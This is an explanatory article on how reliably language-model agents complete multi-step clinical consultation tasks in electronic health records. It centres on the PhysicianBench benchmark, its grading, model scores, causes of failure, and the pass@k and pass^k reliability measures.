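# How Reliably Language Models Complete Multi-Step Clinical Tasks

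## What is a multi-step clinical task, and why do exam scores not measure it?

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next in a document. Given a medical question, it writes an answer one word fragment at a time. For several years, researchers judged these models in medicine mainly by their scores on exam questions. More recently, they have begun testing the models as software that works inside a patient's medical record, where the model looks up results, estimates risk, orders tests and drugs, refers patients to specialists and writes the plan.

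In a multi-step clinical task, each step depends on what the earlier steps found, and a plan that names the right drug does not help the patient if nobody orders it. An exam score does not measure how often a model completes all the steps, or whether it would complete them again if someone reran the same case.

### One patient, from lab result to plan

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on cases from real consultations at Stanford. The project's website gives a brief example of one patient, a 72-year-old man. The model retrieves his lipid panel (a blood test for cholesterol and other fats) and his coronary artery calcium score (a CT measurement of hardened plaque in the heart's arteries). It estimates his ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event at 18% and orders a high-intensity statin, a strong dose of a cholesterol-lowering drug.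 In a full consultation, the doctor would also decide whether he needs a cardiologist and write a note that the next clinician can follow.

Clinicians have names for these parts. Risk stratification means estimating how likely a patient is to come to harm, in order to decide how intensively to treat. In a referral, the doctor sends the man, or just a question about him, to another clinician. If his cholesterol were unexpectedly high, the doctor would look for a cause such as an underactive thyroid. The tests and questions used in that search are called the workup.

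Even the 18% takes some judgement to use. *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* reports that the 2018 American guideline classed a risk between 7.5% and 20% as intermediate. The guideline recommended moderate- to high-intensity treatment after a discussion with the patient, and a calcium score of zero was a reason to hold back. The 2026 revision starts the high-risk band at 10%, according to White (2026) in *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, and for that band the American Heart Association advises cutting LDL cholesterol by at least half. The revision also replaces the older risk equations with a newer set named PREVENT (American Heart Association, *Top Things to Know*, 2026). So the same man can get a different percentage and label depending on the year of his visit. Liu and colleagues do not state which equations gave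 18%.

The man's notes, results, medications and orders are stored in an electronic health record (EHR). Programs can read and write these records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the large EHR vendors support. FHIR gives each kind of entry a fixed form. A lab result is an "Observation", a prescription is a "MedicationRequest", and a referral or an order for a scan is a "ServiceRequest".

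A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, returns the results and calls the model again, repeating until the model makes no more requests. Each request is a tool call. For the 72-year-old, one tool call might search his Observations for LDL cholesterol. The harness runs the search on the record and adds the result to the text the model receives next. A later call might create a MedicationRequest with a drug, a dose and a frequency.

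A harness's design affects what the model has to work with. The harness that Liu and colleagues built offers 14 tools and stops a run after 100 rounds. It also cuts off any search result at 10,000 characters and adds a hint to narrow the search. An agent that requests every lab value for a patient with a long history may therefore receive only the start of the list, which might not include the calcium score.

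### From exams to conversations to records

Early tests of language models in medicine used exam questions, not multi-step clinical tasks. MedQA (Jin et al., 2021) consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna et al., 2025) dates the turning point to late 2022, when Google's Med-PaLM achieved promising but not yet expert scores on such questions. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA in 2023. Question sets of this type have since become too easy to distinguish between strong models. To distinguish between them, *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* pools eight medical datasets, including MedQA, and keeps only questions that fewer than half of its trial models answered correctly.

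Harder questions are still limited by the exam format. An exam question about the 72-year-old would put his age, cholesterol, calcium score and risk into one paragraph and offer a handful of treatments. The question writer has already picked out the relevant facts, and the test-taker doesn't have to order the treatment. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) compares this to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. It also cites a review in the medical journal JAMA, which found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data. Introducing a January 2026 report on the state of clinical AI, Stanford Medicine wrote that many claims of physician-level performance still rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations.

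The next benchmarks tested conversations. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 open-ended health conversations. A conversation has no answer key, so physicians wrote rubrics, which list specific points that a good reply should contain or avoid. For the statin patient, a rubric might include naming a suitable dose and arranging a repeat cholesterol test. A second language model, the LLM judge, then marks each reply against the rubric. These judges make it practical to grade thousands of free-text replies, but they also make mistakes, so *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* treats checking the judge against human experts as part of the method.

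HealthBench comes much closer than MedQA to what people ask of these models, but it still grades what the model writes in reply to information someone else supplied. The model does not look anything up in a record or place any orders.

AgentClinic (2024) already required the model to gather some of the information itself. In the version that *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes, the model under test plays the doctor, while other language models play the patient and report test results. The doctor must name a diagnosis after at most 20 turns. Liu and colleagues cite the finding that this change of format alone can reduce diagnostic accuracy to a tenth of its level on the same kind of material in static form. But AgentClinic grades the final diagnosis, which is only the start of a doctor's work on the statin patient. *How to benchmark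 medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) adds that a score for the endpoint hides how the model reached it. The model may have settled on a diagnosis too early, or ordered tests that the patient did not need, and still reached the correct answer.

MedAgentBench, also from Stanford, moved testing into the health record itself. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) describes a simulated EHR with 100 patient profiles and 785,000 entries, in which models attempted 300 tasks that physicians had written. The best of about a dozen models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, succeeded on 70%. That model dates from 2024, and one of the researchers reported large gains from newer models in follow-up work, so the figure is out of date. The benchmark's design matters more than the score because most of the tasks are single operations, such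 as finding one lab value or placing one order.

A test like that can examine each step in the statin patient's care without showing whether a model can complete them all. Suppose an agent gets each of six steps right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It would then complete all six in 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of cases. Real errors tend to cluster in the same difficult cases, so the true figure could well be higher, but single-step scores aren't enough to calculate it. Measuring it requires running the whole task, as PhysicianBench does. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting medical tests by how much the model does on its own, because strong benchmark scores have not carried over easily to clinical workflows.

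### Why the same case can end differently

Running the whole chain once is still not enough, because a language model can respond differently to exactly the same input. The main reason is the way it writes. At each point the model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

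Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a refund agent with four possible next moves: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order about 64% of the time, escalates 20% of the time, asks for clarification 14% of the time and denies the request 2% of the time. With the same scores, it looks up the order 87% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 45% of the time at temperature 2.

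In a chat, a different token often changes only the wording, but an agent's tokens become tool calls, and a different call returns different information, which shapes every later step. If an agent took its most likely action 95% of the time at each of 20 decision points, it would follow its most likely path from start to finish in only about 36% of runs. Most deviations do no harm, since it seldom matters whether the agent reads the medications or the labs first. A deviation matters when it omits something the case needs, such as the search that would have found the calcium score.

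A language model's output can vary even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the token with the highest score. The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. This can change the scores slightly, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied.

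Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed the size of the effect in September 2025. The company's researchers sent one prompt, a request to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and the texts diverged from there. When the researchers rewrote the underlying routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that the standard software finished in 26.

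*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats variation at temperature 0 as an open problem, and points out that LLM judges rely on the same false assumption that identical input gives identical output. Whether a borderline run passes could therefore depend on variation in the judge as well as in the agent.

In a hospital, an agent may have good reason to act differently on Tuesday than on Monday because a new lab result has arrived. PhysicianBench rules out this source of variation by starting every run from a fresh copy of the same record. Some of the remaining variation is harmless too. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* argues that different lines of sound reasoning can lead to different acceptable decisions, so a change of plan is not an error in itself, but it is an error if one of the plans omits a drug that the patient needs.

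A model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can give the same wrong diagnosis every time. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on 518 exam questions and 90 real rare-disease cases, using five prompts and 100 runs for each combination. The repeatability of a model's answers did not correlate with its diagnostic accuracy. The models were small or old by current standards, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning and how widely the model spread its probabilities, not whether the diagnosis itself changed.

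Patients need a model to succeed consistently, but a model that completes a case once may fail it the next time. Researchers therefore run each case several times and report how often the model completes it in a single attempt (pass@1), at least once in k attempts (pass@k), and in all k attempts (pass^k).

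## How often do frontier models complete a whole consultation task?

Liu and colleagues ran twelve language models on PhysicianBench in spring 2026. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the cases in a single attempt (pass@1). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored highest among the models whose weights anyone can download, at 18.7%. A run earns credit only if it passes every checkpoint in the case, so interpreting these scores requires knowing what the checkpoints require.

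### From a specialist's answer to a test case

The cases come from electronic consultations, or e-consults. A primary care physician writes a question about a patient. A specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice on tests, treatment or referral, which the primary care physician acts on. Liu and colleagues began with 185 of these exchanges at Stanford and kept only cases that needed at least two separate steps of reasoning and several kinds of data from the record. The finished benchmark has 100 tasks.

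E-consults suit this purpose because a specialist has already answered the question for a real patient, so graders can compare the agent's work with that answer. The framing varies, and the agent may have to act as, say, an endocrinologist who has just received a message from a patient. The agent also has to do more than the specialist, who gave advice and left the orders to somebody else. It must reach the decision, place the orders and write the plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

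The tasks cover 21 specialties, with ten each in endocrinology and hematology but one each in oncology and rheumatology. Thirty-four tasks involve a workup or risk stratification, such as following up an abnormal lab result or a chance finding on a scan. Another 27 ask for a treatment plan, 26 for a prescription and 13 for the interpretation of a test or an image.

The paper describes the patient records as real ones that the researchers altered, although the project's website calls them synthetic. The altered records keep much of the clutter of an actual chart. The researchers shifted dates and lab values, replaced names and addresses, and used a language model inside Stanford's secure system to rewrite the clinical notes. They also deleted some coded diagnoses and drugs at random and added plausible but irrelevant ones, so that an agent could not guess the answer from the structure of the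 record.

Nine of the agent's 14 tools search the record, four create entries in it (a prescription, a service request, an appointment or a message), and one writes a file. When the agent places an order, the FHIR server stores it as a new entry that a grader can look for afterwards. By contrast, Liu and colleagues describe the older MedAgentBench as testing the intended action without verifying its effect on the record.

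Every model ran in the same harness, about 300 lines of code with deliberately short instructions. The researchers avoided the vendors' own agent software so that differences in score would come from the models. This makes the comparison fairer but may understate what a model could do in a harness designed for it.

The benchmark has 670 checkpoints in total, between five and nine per task. Some verify that the agent retrieved the right data, some test its reasoning, some look for orders, and some assess the written note. The method of grading depends on what there is to check:

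- Code graders query the FHIR server. For a prescription, the code looks for an entry with the right drug, an acceptable dose and the right frequency, and it ignores anything that was in the record before the task began.
- Hybrid graders handle answers with one correct value but many possible wordings. To check a stroke-risk score, a program calculates the correct number from the record, a language model finds the number in the agent's note, and the program compares the two.
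- LLM judges grade most of the reasoning and documentation, as pass, partial or fail.

Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. A language model helped draft the materials, and a physician then spent about 20 minutes reviewing each task against a checklist that included clinical accuracy and patient safety. An AI agent turned the physician's comments into proposed edits, and physicians approved or rejected each one. Tasks needed at least two rounds of review on average.

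The reviewers had five to twelve years of experience. Eight worked in internal medicine, and one each in cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry. None was an endocrinologist or a hematologist, although those specialties supply a fifth of the tasks. Liu and colleagues reply that a board-certified specialist had already settled the clinical question in each case, so the reviewers only had to confirm that the task matched the specialist's answer. This division of labor is reasonable, but it means that the standard for each case rests largely on one specialist's opinion, and another specialist might have accepted a different plan.

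### One case, from the patient's message to the referral

In the task that Liu and colleagues describe in most detail, the agent plays the endocrinologist of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, which means her adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. She takes hydrocortisone to replace it, 10 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening. She writes to report fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and a poor appetite, and asks whether her dose is high enough.

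Adrenal insufficiency has two main forms. In the primary form, also called Addison's disease, the adrenal glands are damaged and usually stop making aldosterone (a hormone that helps the body retain salt) as well as cortisol. Many of these patients need a second drug, fludrocortisone, to replace the aldosterone. This patient has the secondary form, in which the glands are intact but the pituitary gland no longer signals them to make cortisol. The adrenal glands still make aldosterone, so fludrocortisone brings no benefit and can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and overload the body with fluid.

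The task has six checkpoints. The paper's appendix includes the full log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 tool calls, showing what the model did at each checkpoint.

1. Data retrieval. The agent must find the cause of the condition, the current doses, recent hormone levels, and the trends in blood pressure and heart rate. Opus 4.6 searched thoroughly. It found a heart rate of 105 to 127 and blood pressure as high as 164/86. The coded diagnosis was only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", but the model also found a note of a phone call that stated the cause. The patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, diagnosed in 2019, from long use of steroid eye drops and opioids.
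2. Assessment of the current dose. The agent must recognize that 15 mg a day is at the low end of the usual range of 15 to 25 mg, connect this to the symptoms, and identify the form of the disease. Opus 4.6 got the range right. It then wrote that the patient had primary adrenal insufficiency, although it had just retrieved the note that said otherwise.
3. Dose adjustment. The agent must propose specific new morning and evening doses and give reasons that fit this patient. Opus 4.6 raised the morning dose to 15 mg and left the evening dose at 5 mg.
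4. Cardiology referral. The agent must create a ServiceRequest that refers the patient to cardiology for her unstable blood pressure. Opus 4.6 mentioned a referral in its written plan and never placed the order.
5. Contingency plan. The agent must state what to do if the symptoms do not improve on the new dose.
6. Documentation. The written plan must cover all of these elements and avoid unsafe advice, with fludrocortisone named as an example. Opus 4.6 recommended starting fludrocortisone at 0.1 mg a day.

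The model's reasoning at the second checkpoint had some basis. It cited a high level of renin (a kidney enzyme that rises when the body is short of salt), slightly low sodium, slightly high potassium and an underactive thyroid, all of which can accompany Addison's disease. But the patient's aldosterone was 37 ng/dL, which is not low, and she takes valsartan, a blood pressure drug that itself raises renin. A careful endocrinologist would have weighed both facts and asked why the earlier note differed.

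The referral is less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues describe it as urgent, but the passage they quote from the model's plan recommends cardiology only if blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. Some clinicians might defend waiting. But the instructions asked the agent to address her blood pressure with a suitable referral, and without a ServiceRequest the cardiology clinic would not have been notified.

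The project's website lists a run of this task in which Opus 4.6 passed two of six checkpoints. If this is the run described in the paper, the two passes were the new dose and the contingency plan, because the paper reports failures in the other four areas. With partial credit, this run would score 33%. On PhysicianBench it scores zero, which seems right for a plan that includes a potentially harmful drug. But the missing referral alone would have failed the run, even if the diagnosis had been correct and the rest of the plan excellent.

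### Scores by model and type of work

Liu and colleagues ran each model three times on every task, at the vendor's default temperature and with reasoning effort set to high where the model had that setting. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with the number of tasks of each type in the column headings.

| Model | All tasks (100) | Diagnosis and interpretation (13) | Prescribing (26) | Treatment planning (27) | Workup and risk stratification (34) | Tool calls per task |
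|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3 | 46.2 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 54.9 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | 43.6 | 28.2 | 21.0 | 38.2 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3 | 41.0 | 26.9 | 22.2 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 35.9 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 28.4 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 35.9 | 24.4 | 12.3 | 25.5 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open) | 17.0 | 23.1 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 42.4 |
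| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7 | 20.5 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 18.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 9.8 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 29.7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 30.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 16.7 |

GPT-5.5 completed 139 of its 300 attempts and Opus 4.6 completed 95. The paper gives GPT-5.5's score as 46.3 ± 1.2, but the 1.2 reflects only how much the average varied between the three rounds, not the choice of cases. With 100 tasks, a different sample of similar consultations could easily have moved a score near 46% by several points, and by up to about ten at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-5.5's lead over the rest is larger than that, but the order of the next three models could be due to chance.

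These low totals are compatible with fairly good work on individual steps. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If checkpoints were equally hard and failures were independent, a model would need to pass about 89% of checkpoints to complete 46% of tasks, and Grok-4.20, which completed 5%, would have passed about 65%. These rough figures explain how a model can look competent in most of its log and still fail nearly every task, and why weak and strong models differ much more in task completion than in checkpoint pass rates.

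Treatment planning was the hardest type of task for eight of the twelve models, including the top five. These tasks require a longer-term plan, for example to improve a combination of drugs, to start treatment before the cause is certain, or to manage substance use. Averaged over all twelve models, pass@1 was about 16% on treatment planning and 19% on prescribing, compared with 23% on workups and 24% on diagnosis.

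GPT-5.5 did best on workups and risk stratification, where it completed 54.9% of attempts, 17 points more than Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues cite this lead and suggest that GPT-5.5 gained most on long workups that draw on many sources, but its lead was slightly larger on treatment planning (40.7% against 21.0%). On diagnosis and interpretation, the two models differed by only 2.6 points, or one attempt out of 39. Most of GPT-5.5's advantage therefore came from tasks in which the agent has to assemble a long list of actions, and almost none came from interpreting a result.

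The breakdown by specialty is much less informative, because the groups are small. GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 59.0% in endocrinology to 29.2% in nephrology and urology, where three Claude models scored 33.3%. The nephrology and urology group has only eight tasks, and each Claude model completed eight of its 24 attempts while GPT-5.5 completed seven. A hospital could not use a one-attempt difference to choose a model for its kidney patients. In immunology and infectious disease, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 tied at 38.9%.

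All of these figures describe single attempts. When the researchers counted only tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in all three runs, its score fell to 28%.

### Where the failed runs go wrong

Averaged over the twelve models, 50% of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 19% orders and other actions, 18% documentation and 12% data retrieval. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck, ahead of the mechanics of using the tools.

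The data don't fully support that conclusion. These are shares of all failures, and a type of checkpoint that appears more often will produce more failures even if it is no harder than the others. Three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal case test reasoning, and the other three test retrieval, orders and documentation, one each. If every task had that mix and every checkpoint were equally hard, reasoning would account for 50% of failures and each of the other types for 17%, which is close to the observed shares. One task can't represent the whole benchmark, but showing that reasoning is harder for the models would require comparing failure rates for each type of checkpoint.

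The same problem affects the comparison between models. Documentation accounts for 28% of GPT-5.5's failures but only 13% of Grok-4.20's. The researchers suggest that stronger models write fuller notes and lose marks for omissions, while weaker models avoid this by writing very little. But it is hard to see why a rubric that penalizes omissions would spare a minimal note. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5 fails fewer reasoning checkpoints, so documentation failures make up a larger share of a smaller total. In the detailed comparison with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 had fewer failures in every category.

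That comparison, which sorts both models' failures by cause, is more useful than the overall shares. In clinical reasoning, most failures were omissions or near misses. The agent identified the right problem and the right kind of treatment but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare in both models, so the adrenal run is unusual in that a wrong diagnosis caused much of the failure.

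Some of these omissions are more serious than others. If the plan names a drug without a dose, the next clinician has to work it out. If it leaves out monitoring for a drug that can damage the kidneys, nobody may notice the harm in time. PhysicianBench treats both as failures, so the pass rate alone does not distinguish a plan that a supervising doctor could fix in a minute from one that would injure the patient.

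Failures in placing orders have a more uniform cause. The agent usually wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order, as with the cardiology referral. A doctor reading the note might think the referral has already been made. These errors are easier to catch than most because software can compare the actions in a note with the orders on the server without medical judgement. Order failures made up a similar share of each model's failures, from 14% to 21%.

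*MedHarnessBench* (October 2026) reuses 342 tasks from PhysicianBench and two other healthcare benchmarks and keeps their original graders. It also measures how the agent and its harness reached the result, including whether each required care action reached its intended state and whether the evidence belongs to the right patient. With these measures, a developer can tell whether a failed task needs a better model or a harness that asks the agent to confirm its orders.

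Most documentation failures resulted from earlier errors. In the adrenal run, the final plan was unsafe because it repeated the wrong diagnosis. Retrieval failures were the smallest category, at 10% of failures for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and most occurred because the agent never requested the data. The strongest models mostly find what they need in the record, and they fail more tasks because of how they use it.

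### Why GPT-5.5 came out ahead

Liu and colleagues also compared the two leading models task by task and found that GPT-5.5 reported what was in the record more faithfully and covered the required items more completely. Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record, as when it described a patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid) although the record listed pantoprazole, a drug of that type. It also sometimes described a lab result in general terms where the task required the number. GPT-5.5 included every blood test in a standard workup, for example, while Opus 4.6 typically ordered or listed fewer.

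The researchers do not attribute GPT-5.5's advantage to greater medical knowledge. The two models reached wrong conclusions at similar rates, and in eight tasks Opus 4.6 did better while GPT-5.5 made the kinds of mistake that Opus 4.6 made elsewhere. The results by task type fit this explanation. A workup has a fairly standard list of tests, so a thorough model can gain a lot without better judgement, but thoroughness helps less when interpreting a single result.

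The paper also links GPT-5.5's lead to deeper searching. GPT-5.5 made many more tool calls than Opus 4.6 on the tasks where it had the advantage, and averaged 41.9 calls against 25.2 over the whole benchmark. This may be part of the explanation, but the number of calls predicts little about completion rates across the other models. Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more calls than GPT-5.5 and completed 17% of its attempts. GPT-5.4 made nearly as many and completed 27.7%, while Opus 4.7 completed 29.3% with only 16.2 calls. In the adrenal case, Opus 4.6 made 44 calls and retrieved the note that contained the answer. More searching helps when a model would otherwise miss something, but not when it misinterprets what it has already found.

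### Scores after the spring of 2026

Models have improved quickly since Liu and colleagues ran their tests, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher than 46% with the same tools. The project's leaderboard did not show this on June 20, 2026, when it still listed the same twelve models with the same scores. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of healthcare tests that other researchers published in November, includes all 100 cases and keeps the rule that a case counts only if every checkpoint passes.

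The newest scores for named models come from a different kind of test. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 17 medical benchmarks, including PhysicianBench, inside a simulated hospital record system, which the agent views through screenshots and operates by clicking and typing. In this setting, GPT-6.1 Terra completed 10% of the PhysicianBench tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash completed none.

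Each of those three scores comes from single attempts at ten tasks, because the researchers ran the expensive commercial models on only a tenth of the material. GPT-6.1 Terra completed one of its ten tasks. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, and no successes in ten with a rate as high as 30%. The comparison leaves out the Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 series.

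The results on all 100 tasks are firmer and also very low. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the best score, 3%. The older Kimi-K2.6 completed 17% of attempts through the FHIR tools in the spring, but that test required different skills, so the lower scores here don't show a decline.

Qiao and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash the same 601 tasks from all 17 benchmarks twice, once with direct access to the data and once through the screen. On the group of benchmarks that includes PhysicianBench, its average score fell from 69.3 with direct access to 43.5 through the screen. With direct access, an agent can put all its search conditions into one request, while on the screen it has to find the right field and notice which filters are still active from the last search. In one task, the agent looked for a patient's full history of contraceptive use while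 an old filter limited the results to 2018 to 2020. It later cleared the dates but never repeated the search. In 98 of the 601 tasks, the agent clicked or typed on the wrong control or in the wrong record.

This probably affects long tasks more than short ones. MedUIGym stops an agent after 100 actions, and each click or text entry counts as one. A PhysicianBench task takes about 27 tool calls, even though a single call can run a whole search or place a complete order. On a screen, each search or order may take several actions.

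Results also depend on the harness. When Qiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, its success rate on 559 tasks rose from 55.3% to 64.6%. On the tasks it solved in both harnesses, the median number of actions fell from 23 to 17. This suggests that using the same harness for every model, as PhysicianBench does, understates what some models can do.

On the same screen, GPT-6.1 Terra completed all 30 of the mostly single-step MedAgentBench tasks it attempted, but only one of the ten it attempted from PhysicianBench. Among the models that attempted every task, the best scores were 87% on MedAgentBench and 3% on PhysicianBench. Qiao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who has a drug-resistant urinary tract infection and is about to start chemotherapy. The agent has to assess kidney function, choose an antibiotic suited to the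 result, and document that the choice is safe. It fails the task if it misses any of these steps.

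## How much of that success repeats when the same case is run again?

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.3% of its attempts on PhysicianBench but completed only 28% of the tasks in all three runs. A hospital would normally run an agent once per patient, so it needs to know how much of the 46.3% comes from tasks the model completes reliably rather than only some of the time. The published scores are enough to calculate this.

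### Measures for repeated runs

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of completing a particular case each time it starts afresh. It misses the case in k attempts only if it fails k times in a row, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. If p is 0.7, three attempts produce at least one success 97% of the time and three successes 34% of the time. A benchmark contains many cases, each with its own p, and averages over them:

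- pass@1 = average of p
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = average of p^k

All three are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

Researchers first used pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, for models that write code. One success in ten is useful there because good automatic tests can identify the version that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, for work where nobody can choose the best attempt. Its agents handled customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with a second language model playing the customer. A run passed only if the database ended in the one correct state and the agent had told the customer what they needed to know. OpenAI's gpt-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of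 the shop's tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. Those scores are long out of date, but later benchmarks, including PhysicianBench, adopted the measure.

The names pass@k and pass^k differ by one character, and even specialists mix them up. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a paper about reliability, reports gpt-4o's 25% as "pass@8". Read literally, that would mean the model solved only a quarter of the tasks even with eight tries at each.

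In a clinic, pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, would be useful only if somebody could pick out the correct plan from the three. Most clinical plans have no automatic test, and a physician who reads three plans closely enough to choose has probably done much of the consultation already. The hospital gets one run per patient and doesn't know whether it is a good one, so pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed, is more relevant, even though nobody would treat the same patient three times.

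### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Nobody can observe p directly. Researchers see only that an agent completed a task c times in n runs. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimators, meaning formulas that would be right on average if someone repeated the whole experiment many times:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula gives the fraction of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if an agent passes a task in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 pairs of runs are two successes, so the task's pass^2 value is 0.54 before averaging. With three runs and k = 3, there is only one group, so a task counts toward pass^3 if the agent passed it all three times and toward pass@3 if the agent passed it at least once.

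The simpler alternative is the plug-in estimate, which uses the observed rate c/n as if it were p. With few runs, this can be badly wrong. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, its chance of three successes in a row is 12.5%, but the plug-in estimate from three runs averages 25%, because it is above zero even when the agent passed only once or twice. The plug-in estimate of pass@3 is too low, averaging 75% when the true value is 87.5%.

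### The 100 tasks behind GPT-5.5's score

GPT-5.5 passed 28 of 100 tasks in all three runs, 21 in two, 13 in one and 38 in none. These counts can be derived from three published figures. Its pass@1 of 46.3% means 139 successes in 300 runs, and its pass^3 of 28.0% means it passed 28 tasks all three times, which accounts for 84 of those successes. The other 55 came from tasks it passed once or twice, and only one split of them also gives the published pass@3 of 57.4%.

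If 28 tasks were passed three times, 21 twice and 13 once, the total is 28 × 3 + 21 × 2 + 13 = 139 successes. In the plug-in estimate for pass@3, 1 − (1 − c/3)³, a task passed twice counts as 26/27 and a task passed once as 19/27, which gives 28 + 20.2 + 9.1 = 57.4 (after rounding). With 20 tasks passed twice and 15 once, the result would be 57.8, and with 22 and 11 it would be 56.9. These counts are reconstructed, and Liu and colleagues do not print them. But the same arithmetic yields whole numbers of tasks that match the published scores for all twelve models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

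GPT-5.5 solved 62 PhysicianBench tasks at least once, although the published pass@3 is 57.4%. The paper prints the unbiased formula for pass@3, which would give 62.0%, but the published figure fits the plug-in estimate. For pass^3, the paper prints the plug-in formula, c³/n³, which would give 34.7%, but the published 28.0% matches the unbiased count. The two estimators seem to have been swapped between the text and the table. The 28% is unaffected, but anyone comparing PhysicianBench's pass@3 with a benchmark that counts tasks solved at least once should use 62%.

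### Why cubing the single-run score gives the wrong answer

GPT-5.5's pass^3, the share of tasks it passed in all three runs, is almost three times the 9.9% given by cubing its average pass rate of 46.3%. Cubing the average would be correct only if every task were equally hard for the model. In that case, GPT-5.5 would have passed about 10 of the 100 tasks three times, 35 twice, 40 once and 15 never. In fact, 66 tasks ended the same way in all three runs, compared with the 25 expected if all tasks were equally hard.

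A model that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass^3 of 50%, not 12.5%. GPT-5.5 falls between this model and one that has the same chance of passing every task. Khanal and colleagues tested the shortcut on their own data and found that it failed systematically. Pass^k requires only that the attempts at each task be independent and have the same chance of success, according to *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of banking work. PhysicianBench should come close to meeting this condition because every run starts from a fresh copy of the record. The shortcut fails there mainly because the tasks differ, so its failure doesn't imply that one run influences the next.

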